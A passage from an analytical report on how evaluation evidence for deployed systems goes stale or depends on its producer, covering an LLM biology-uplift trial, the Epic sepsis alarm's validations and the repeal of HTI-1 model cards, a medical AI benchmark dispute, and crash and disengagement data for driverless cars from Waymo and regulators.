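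The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 11.72 ECI points above Opus 4. By that measure, the trial was further behind the frontier at publication than the median paper in *Frontier Lag* was at the time of testing. By May 2026 the leading models included GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have released stronger ones since.

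ECI measures general capability, though, and a model with a higher score may not help a beginner more in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but they did their tasks on a computer. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that participants needed to see techniques that are hard to convey in text.

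The trial's own transcripts provide more direct evidence about newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, presents an analysis of them by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The mid-2025 models often gave participants wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. In the same analysis, models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This evidence weakens the case for applying the trial's result to current models, but it does not replace a new trial, because beginners may still misunderstand correct advice or carry it out badly.

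No later randomised trial of novices in a laboratory appears to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence on laboratory tasks.

A regulator can infer from the trial that mid-2025 models, even without safety classifiers, probably did not give unsupervised beginners a very large advantage over eight weeks, but not that the advantage from later models would be similarly small. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may be unsuitable for estimating worst-case risk from frontier models. The trial's age does not show that newer models are dangerous either, so the regulator is left uncertain. Whether to require safeguards in the meantime depends on how bad the harm would be and what the safeguards cost.

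The control group's result doesn't depend on an AI model, so it should stay useful longer than the trial's other results. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how well beginners would do without AI, and those surveyed forecast an average success rate of 12%, about twice the actual rate. Researchers can use the actual rate when deciding how many people to recruit for a future study.

In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors reports that its results led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once respondents had seen the results and each other's predictions. Respondents also predicted that if a repeat of the study found a fivefold advantage from AI, an outbreak caused by humans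 would be twice as likely. Their estimates therefore depend on a measurement that nobody has repeated with newer models.

### Products that change after the test

A deployer can sometimes keep using the model that researchers tested, but users of consumer products often cannot, because the developer replaces the model without renaming the product.

A randomised study by Oxford University researchers found that people who asked AI for health advice often got wrong answers, mostly because of how they asked their questions. The study tested GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. By the time Axios published *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2, so a reader who applied the findings to ChatGPT would have been judging it by a model it no longer used.

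Gringras and Salahshoor note that the researchers registered their plan in advance and identified their models, and attribute the problem to how later readers cite such work, not to the researchers. The update also does not invalidate the finding. If people leave out important symptoms when they describe an illness, a more knowledgeable model still gets an incomplete description. It might ask better follow-up questions, but only another study with real users could show whether that solves the problem.

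Updates create a particular difficulty for organisations that have already approved a tool. If a clinic tests a chatbot in March and the vendor changes the underlying model in June, the clinic's own evidence is out of date even though the clinic has changed nothing. A developer's interface for programmers may offer a dated version that stays fixed, which delays the problem until the developer withdraws that version. (Performance can also shift while the software stays the same, when a hospital's patients or practices change. The next section takes up such a case.)

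### Dates, expiry conditions and retesting

The easiest remedy is for researchers to state which model they tested and when. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and want journals to reject papers that omit the three most important items: the exact model version, whether the paper claims to describe the frontier or some lesser tier, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that this would add about two sentences to a paper. The test date is not among the three, although missing dates caused most of the audit's uncertainty. The checklist's separate specification does treat a missing date as grounds for rejection, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two versions.

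When a study clearly dates the models it tested, later work can repeat the date. Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary for general readers, also describes the models as mid-2025. The biosecurity review repeated the label when it cited the trial, so its readers can see how old the evidence is, though not what has changed since.

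An expiry condition would go further by stating what would make a finding lapse. None of the 20 evaluation reports examined in *Audit Cards* included one (see the previous section). A fixed period is easy to administer but crude, because a study of a model that a deployer still runs unchanged may be valid for years, while a negative finding about frontier models may not last six months. It would be better to tie expiry to events, so that evidence might lapse for a deployer when the vendor changes the model, its instructions or its safety filters, and for a regulator concerned with the frontier when a new model passes a threshold.

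Such thresholds are hard to set. *Frontier Lag* uses 12 ECI points as the size of a typical step between model generations. If a regulator had applied that figure to the laboratory trial, counting from Claude Opus 4, the release of Opus 4.6 would have brought the finding within 0.28 points of expiry in the month the finding was published. Counting from GPT-5, which participants had for less than a third of the sessions, could have delayed expiry considerably. The regulator would also need to decide what happens when a finding expires. Automatic restrictions would give developers a reason to dispute the threshold, but if expiry had no consequences, the condition would only mark the finding as out of date.

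Retesting gives the user new evidence but costs more. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model's training and preparing its release, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR's post therefore proposes a trial about every six months rather than one for every model, with benchmark tests of each new model in between. It also considers a continuous trial that keeps recruiting participants as models appear. Later trials should cost less per model tested, because most costs are fixed. According to the post, the main shortage is of skilled staff.

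Even on this schedule, if each trial took six months to publish, as the first one did, the newest result would always describe models between six months and a year old. At the average pace from 2023 to 2026, the frontier would have moved 6 to 12 points in that time. Benchmarks could fill the gap only if trials showed how benchmark scores translate into laboratory results, and so far there has been only one large trial. Asking each new model the original participants' questions would be cheaper, but it would show only whether the advice had improved, not whether beginners could use it.

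The proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. That is possible when people use the model through the developer's own servers. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numerical values needed to run it), users can keep their copies, and a trial that finishes six months later cannot inform the release decision. A regulator that wants trial evidence for such a model has to ask for it before release.

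## A hospital sepsis alarm validated by its vendor

A tool can perform differently in two hospitals that run the same software, because hospitals differ in their patients and in how they treat and record illness. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record systems, released it in 2018 to warn staff about patients likely to develop sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. By 2021 the company counted 170 customers for it, representing hundreds of US hospitals, although no independent team had published a test of it. Epic has since released a better version, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the original.

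### What the alarm predicts

The original model is a fixed formula that combines items from a patient's record, including orders for antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert.

Epic built and validated the formula on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It told customers that the formula's area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

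Calculating an AUC requires deciding which patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic used billing codes to identify the patients and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the first outside test, objected to both choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He said that hospitals bill differently, and that a model built this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise and when. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a different definition from the one that matters to patients.

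### The test at Michigan Medicine

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. The study counted a case as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code plus signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%), and the model predicted it with an AUC of 0.63.

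At Michigan Medicine's threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of patients without it (its specificity). It flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

The alarm flagged 183 septic patients who did not receive antibiotics promptly. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes them as 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians missed, but they are 7% of all septic patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 septic patients whom the alarm missed still got timely antibiotics, so about 680 did not. The alarm therefore flagged 183 of roughly 870 late-treated patients,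 or about 21%, which is still poor but three times the 7% that Jercich reports.

### How timing changes the score

The different definitions of sepsis probably explain much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another hospital study of the original model. That study identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

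The timing of the scores matters at least as much. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, discarding more of the late scores each time.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
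| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at ten o'clock and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the formula counts it as a sign of sepsis, and the alarm goes off at a quarter past. A test that includes this score counts it as a correct prediction, although the doctor learned nothing from the alarm. Such cases are common, because clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the septic hospitalisations. When only scores from before such orders were included, the model did no better than chance. Part of the drop in performance may be due to how little the record contains that early, but a hospital that wants an early warning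 needs the model to work then.

### Epic's reply

Epic told reporters that the Michigan researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning that should come before real use. The company said their threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one with fewer false alarms.

Hospitals do have to make that choice, but the reply does not account for the result. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and Michigan Medicine's own operations committee had chosen it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more septic patients than the two-thirds already missed. It would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

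Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company says customers' administrators could see the full formula and its customer website gave accuracy figures. A hospital that already had the product could therefore check a good deal, but researchers elsewhere could not. The Michigan team complained that vendors' confidential performance documents had not been peer reviewed.

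The company's other evidence was a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Deaths are a better measure of an alarm's value than an AUC, but comparing death rates before and after the alarm's introduction can mislead. Staff looking harder for sepsis record more mild cases, so the death rate among recorded cases can fall even if the alarm saves nobody. Dutta and colleagues raise this problem about a before-and-after study of Epic's model that found 44% lower odds of death. They know of no other evidence that the model may improve outcomes.

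### Counting the alarms

A hospital deciding whether to switch on the alarm can turn Michigan's sensitivity and specificity into numbers of patients. The table shows these numbers for 1,000 admissions at a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis and at one where 2% do.

| Per 1,000 admissions | 7% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| True alarms (33% of septic patients) | 23 | 7 |
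| Missed cases | 47 | 13 |
| False alarms (17% of other patients) | 158 | 167 |
| Patients examined per true alarm | 8 | 26 |

The second hospital gets slightly more false alarms and less than a third as many true ones. For the alarm to be worthwhile, the benefit of one true alarm must outweigh the harm of about 7 false ones at the first hospital and about 25 at the second. The AUC could still be the same at both, because it compares a septic patient with a non-septic one regardless of how many there are of each.

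The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to the next. But the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital with few sepsis cases might therefore get better results than those in the table, though it would have to test the model to find out.

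The hospital also has to decide how useful a true alarm is, since an alarm for a patient who is already receiving antibiotics adds little. At Michigan, 6,971 hospitalisations triggered an alert, and 183 of those, or one in 38, were septic patients who got antibiotics late. If checking a flagged patient took ten minutes, staff would spend a little over six hours for each late-treated patient they found. Many hospitals would accept that for a disease in which every hour of delay raises the risk of death, provided the alert led to faster treatment. The Michigan study could not show that it would, and staff who see seven false alarms for every true one may stop responding to them. Epic was right that an alarm with a low AUC can still help some patients, but whether it helps enough depends on who responds to it and what else they would be doing.

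### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, and each hospital trains Epic's design on its own past patients. It also replaces billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of organ failure around the time a clinician suspects infection. In practice, researchers infer suspicion from orders for antibiotics and for cultures (laboratory tests for infection).

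Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outsiders broadly confirmed the vendor's figures. Every site had done local training, which probably helped, so the study does not show how the model performs without it.

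The alarm still performed very differently across the four sites. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. Michigan would have had about 163 false alarms per 1,000 encounters, roughly as many as with the old model in the table above, while MetroHealth in Cleveland would have had about 40. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

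The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, though clinicians may find it easier to recognise patients who arrive already very ill.

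Live alerts could also have made the model look more accurate than it was. A nurse who receives an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help classify the patient as septic. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the new version, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not study whether the new version reduced deaths.

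Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians while they ran the revised model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same patients. Under the definition that Medicare uses for its quality measure, the AUC was 0.94, and at a balanced threshold about 7% of flagged patients had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was lower, at 0.89, but about 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. A buyer choosing by AUC would have preferred the Medicare result, even though it has more false alarms for each true one, mainly because the Medicare definition counts fewer than half as many patients as septic.

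A high AUC can also come from including many patients in whom sepsis is easy to rule out. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. To help on the wards, the model has to distinguish between admitted patients, and its AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department.

The revised model depends less on clinicians' actions than the old one did. When Dutta and colleagues discarded scores from after the first order for cultures or antibiotics, the Sepsis-3 result did not fall, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The new version therefore gives some warning before doctors suspect sepsis, though how much depends on which order is treated as the sign of suspicion.

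### Hospitals that can test and hospitals that cannot

The silent run at Mass General Brigham shows what a thorough local test involves. Staff matched the model's inputs to the hospital's records and trained the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters. They then collected scores for five and a half months, reviewed a random sample of patient records to check the sepsis labels, and compared thresholds before anyone decided whether to use the alarm.

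Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues. An editorial published with the 2021 validation urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work, just as they employ clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients.

Small hospitals have too few sepsis cases to measure an alarm's accuracy precisely, and hiring more staff would not change that. The Mass General Brigham data include two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 19 cases of sepsis under the Medicare definition in five and a half months. If an alarm caught six of the 19, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 15% to 54%, so the hospitals could not tell a nearly useless alarm from a fairly good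 one. Collecting enough cases would take years, and the vendor might have replaced the model by then.

Such hospitals could test the alarm together. The four health systems in the 2026 validation used the same definitions, ran the analysis separately and pooled only the results, without sharing patient data. But a pooled figure can hide differences between hospitals, and someone has to write the shared analysis and pay for it. Epic is well placed to do both because it supplies all the hospitals with the software, but they would then depend again on the vendor's evaluation of its own product. A university or a hospital association could run the same analysis with less at stake in the result.

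### A disclosure rule that lasted two years

US regulators tried to give hospitals better information from vendors. In 2023 the federal health department adopted a rule known as HTI-1, which applies to certified electronic health records. Certification matters commercially, because hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. The rule required vendors to provide "source attributes" for predictive tools supplied with those records. Also known as the model card, these were meant to show how a tool was developed, trained and validated, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*. The duty took effect at the start of 2025. (A later section covers developers' more general duties to inform deployers.)

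In December 2025 the department proposed to abolish the model card requirement in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the department did so because nobody had shown that the disclosures were clinically useful and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI. The first reason has some merit, since vendors and hospitals pay for documents that busy staff may never read. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year, which left little time to show that the disclosures were useful. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association, which represents many of the intended readers, asked the department to keep the requirement.

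The department's final rule, published in October 2026, removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but still abolished the model card. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule removes all the source-attribute requirements and vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that vendors may still have obligations under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some products, FDA rules. Hospitals that want the information will mostly have to negotiate for it, which is easier for a large health system than for a rural hospital.

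A model card stating that Epic identified sepsis by billing codes could have helped buyers of the original sepsis model. A hospital with a data scientist might then have questioned the AUC. But Michigan Medicine could not have learned from any disclosure by Epic how the model would perform on its own patients.

### A disputed comparison of medical AI tools

Clinicians now face a similar problem with AI tools that answer medical questions. A 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* compared general-purpose language models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with two products built for medicine, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models scored higher on a series of medical benchmarks.

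Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, sets out OpenEvidence's three objections:

- The general models had already seen common benchmark questions and their answers.
- HealthBench, a benchmark created by OpenAI, rewards arbitrary matters of style. In one example, OpenEvidence lost 20% for not using a particular email header.
- The paper's first version relied on these two flawed datasets alone, and the researchers added a third test, called RCQ, only after reviewers complained.

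The objections differ in strength. If a model has memorised the answers, its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new patient. But the same concern applies to the perfect score that OpenEvidence itself had advertised on the US Medical Licensing Examination, whose questions and answers are also widely discussed in print and online. The complaint about style is serious if the email example is typical, but one example cannot establish that. OpenAI's authorship is a reason to be careful when judging OpenAI's own models, but it does not obviously favour Google's or Anthropic's.

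Kucharski confirms part of the third objection from the published peer reviews. The reviewers warn of circularity, because the same institutions and methods influence how people design benchmarks, score answers and improve models. Adding a test during review is a normal response to such criticism and does not count against the paper. A custom test is less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, though its results still depend on who wrote the questions and how they scored the answers.

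Vendors' objections are sometimes valid. Another 2026 study, in *Nature Health*, found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. OpenAI replied that the researchers had forced the model to choose an answer after a single message, and that most of the errors came from one scenario. When OpenAI let the model respond freely, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases. A group at Macquarie University reached a similar conclusion about the test's format, which makes OpenAI's reply more credible.

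A clinician could reasonably conclude from the *Nature Medicine* comparison that a product built for medicine is not necessarily more accurate than a general model, but the scores do not show which would lead to better care. In a study of nearly 1,500 patient visits at Kenyan clinics, also described by Kucharski, an AI tool's recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time. Yet clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their notes, and when they followed its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones. To choose between these products, a clinic would have to record which suggestions its staff accept and what happens to the patients afterwards.

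## Self-driving car safety data supplied by the operator

A company that runs driverless taxis, such as Waymo, is both developer and deployer. It has the fullest records of how its cars perform, and regulators, cities and passengers rely on it for most of what they know about that performance. But a serious crash usually also results in a police report or an insurance claim that the company did not write, which outsiders can use to check part of the company's evidence.

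### Federal crash reports

The US vehicle safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies in this field to report crashes since 2021. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate but require a human driver to supervise them throughout.

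A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and the result was serious enough.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
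| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the following month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

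NHTSA introduced the $1,000 threshold in 2025. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, unless they have different information, and dropped the monthly filings from companies with no crashes. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's notice about renewing the scheme, explains that minor collisions seldom gave investigators anything to act on. Collecting fewer reports is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but for anyone tracking safety over time, a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may come from the new rules.

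The notice describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. Some commenters asked the agency to collect fleet mileage, but it declined because this would change the focus of the scheme and burden companies, and because it can request mileage when it investigates. It also declined to require independent verification because this would delay reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it checks police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints for crashes that companies may have left out.

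NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving Level 2 systems. These totals can't be used to tell which technology is safer, because they don't include miles driven and the two groups report different kinds of crashes. NHTSA also found that some companies had misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems in earlier reports, and others had done the reverse. The reporting order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation.

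### Why disengagement counts mislead

Until 2026, California required companies testing autonomous cars to report their miles and their disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode after a failure, or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Lin, Guo and colleagues note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) presented the reports as records of each company's testing, not as a comparison between companies.

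Comparing fleets by miles per disengagement can mislead, because the figure depends partly on when test drivers are told to take over. Suppose two fleets each drive 100,000 miles on the same roads with a test driver in every car. Fleet A's operator tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and Fleet B's operator tells its drivers to wait until they are certain the car is making a mistake.

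| Per 100,000 miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Situations that would end in a crash if nobody took over | 10 | 20 |
| Takeovers in those situations | 10 | 18 |
| Takeovers in situations that would have ended harmlessly | 190 | 22 |
| Disengagements reported | 200 | 40 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | 2,500 |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 |

Fleet B's software makes twice as many dangerous mistakes as Fleet A's, and Fleet B has had two crashes while Fleet A has had none, yet Fleet B looks five times better by miles per disengagement. An outsider cannot correct for this because the first three rows depend on judgements about what would have happened without a takeover, and only the company has the recordings needed to make those judgements.

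Routes affect disengagement counts as much as caution does. Suppose Fleet A drives 100,000 miles, half of them downtown, with 3.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and half in quiet suburbs, with 0.5, for a total of 200. If it drives the same distance with only a tenth of the miles downtown, the total falls to 80. The company has cut its disengagements by 60% without improving the software, and has probably learned less from its testing.

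Counting disengagements also discourages care, because a company that expects the public to rank it by that count has a reason to tell its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over.

### What California collects now

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that replace disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also describes the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the definition in the regulation. If the regulator could read its own rule that way, companies may well have read it differently from one another.

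Under the new rules, companies testing with a driver report takeovers made in response to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. This should remove many of Fleet A's 190 harmless takeovers from the count. Stakeholders had asked for the change, partly to avoid overreporting. The company still has to judge which takeovers qualify, and it may decide that a car that misjudges a gap in traffic while all its parts work as designed has not had a "system failure".

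Other additions leave less to judgement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking, immobilised vehicles, a wider range of collisions and miles driven. Some duties take effect later than others. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies have not changed.

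A company that wants to move from testing to commercial service must also supply evidence with its application. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* asks for the company's test miles, copies of the crash reports it sent to NHTSA in the past year, and a description of its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case. It asks for a description of the supporting evidence because the full evidence can be long and technical, so those experts may have to judge the argument without seeing all the evidence for it.

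The required mileage is 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for an ordinary car. By the arithmetic in the first section, even 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above about 60 per million miles, while human drivers in cities have a few per million. The requirement can keep out a system that fails often, but a regulator needs far more miles to show that a system is as safe as a human driver.

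### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

A team at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers driving with nobody behind the wheel up to the end of January 2025. Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website, without journal review.

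The researchers divided the number of Waymo crashes in the federal database by the company's mileage. They built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and public estimates of traffic, limited to the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places. They then compared the rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse.

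Waymo's rate was lower than the human benchmark on all three outcomes, and the differences were statistically significant. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher than that of human drivers for any of the 11 crash types, though the rarer types had too few crashes to detect a moderate difference.

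The intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the inputs. Mileage is the input that only Waymo holds, but the company would have to overstate it greatly to produce a large false reduction. If its true rate equaled the human rate, Waymo would have to report five times its real mileage to show an 80% reduction, and 25 times to show a 96% reduction. Errors of that size would be difficult to hide in cities where people can see roughly how many Waymo cars are on the street.

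Waymo also supplies the crash count, because it writes its own federal crash reports. An outsider can compare those reports with police records and news stories, and an injured person has good reason to complain if a crash is missing. These checks work well for serious crashes but poorly for minor ones.

Anyone can rebuild the human benchmark, but doing so requires judgement. Many drivers never report minor injuries to the police, so researchers raise the human injury-crash rate to compensate. If a study raises that rate by half and finds that self-driving cars have 80% fewer injury crashes, the same data would show a 70% reduction without the adjustment. Counts of airbag deployments are a better test in this respect because they depend less on whether anyone reported an injury.

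A second study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), uses insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo faced nine liability claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, where the claims history of human drivers would predict about 78 and 26. The research team came from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, and Waymo again supplied the mileage, so this is not an independent replication. The study is still useful because other people filed the claims, and they gained nothing by making Waymo look safe.

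Neither study shows whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, and more if there were any. The peer-reviewed study covers less than a fifth of that. It also averages several years of driving, during which Waymo kept changing its software, and it provides little evidence about roads and weather the cars had not yet encountered.

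### Who defines the evidence

Lin and colleagues use these records to argue that people often treat data collected for compliance as if it were designed for comparison. They describe several ways that accurate data can fail to support a conclusion. An event such as a disengagement may not measure safety. A count may come without the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate a rate. The cars may have driven in easier conditions than those the claim covers. Companies may also differ in which events they can detect or choose to record.

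An operator can define the evidence by deciding what counts as an event, which human drivers to compare its cars with, and which internal measurements to release. The party with the best access to the data is therefore often the least independent. Lin and colleagues see this tension in an earlier Waymo study of 7.14 million miles. Nobody could have calculated crash rates from the public crash database without the company's mileage, but the company's involvement also made it important that others could examine the method.

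They argue that excluding the operator would make a rigorous evaluation impossible in many cases, and they do not conclude that evaluation by operators is invalid. They would let operators take part if the operators disclose how they collected the data, which definitions they used and how they built the comparison. Outside audits, replication and controlled access to the data could then reduce the remaining doubt.

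The paper proposes an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to a claim. Evaluators would settle the claim before choosing the evidence, much as Gekker and colleagues advise in the first section. They would do this before deployment, because nobody can later recover information that the system never recorded. The Waymo comparison already meets much of the proposal, since it has stated outcomes, a denominator and a defined set of roads. A table of miles per disengagement fails at the first step, because it includes no statement of what the number is supposed to show.

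This position paper presents no new crash data, and its contract is conceptual. It also relies heavily on disclosure, but even if a company fully explains its definitions, readers can judge whether they are sensible but cannot tell whether the company recorded every event that met them.

The standards for judging such studies also come partly from the companies. Lin and colleagues cite the RAVE checklist, under which researchers comparing automated cars with human drivers should match crash outcomes, locations and road types. Scanlon and Kusano, two of the researchers behind Waymo's comparisons, helped write the checklist with researchers from outside the company. The advice is sound, and people who have done this work are well placed to give it, but when Scanlon and Kusano follow the checklist in their own studies, they are meeting a standard they helped to write.

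### An operator that publishes less

Outsiders assessing Tesla's driving systems depend heavily on what the company chooses to release. Its main product in this field, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a Level 2 system sold to car owners. California's rules for autonomous vehicles exclude systems that need a human to monitor them, so the state does not receive mileage for it. Tesla also held a permit to test autonomous cars in California, but reported no autonomous miles there from 2020 to 2024. With no reported miles, it had no disengagements to report, so the absence of disengagements is not evidence of safety.

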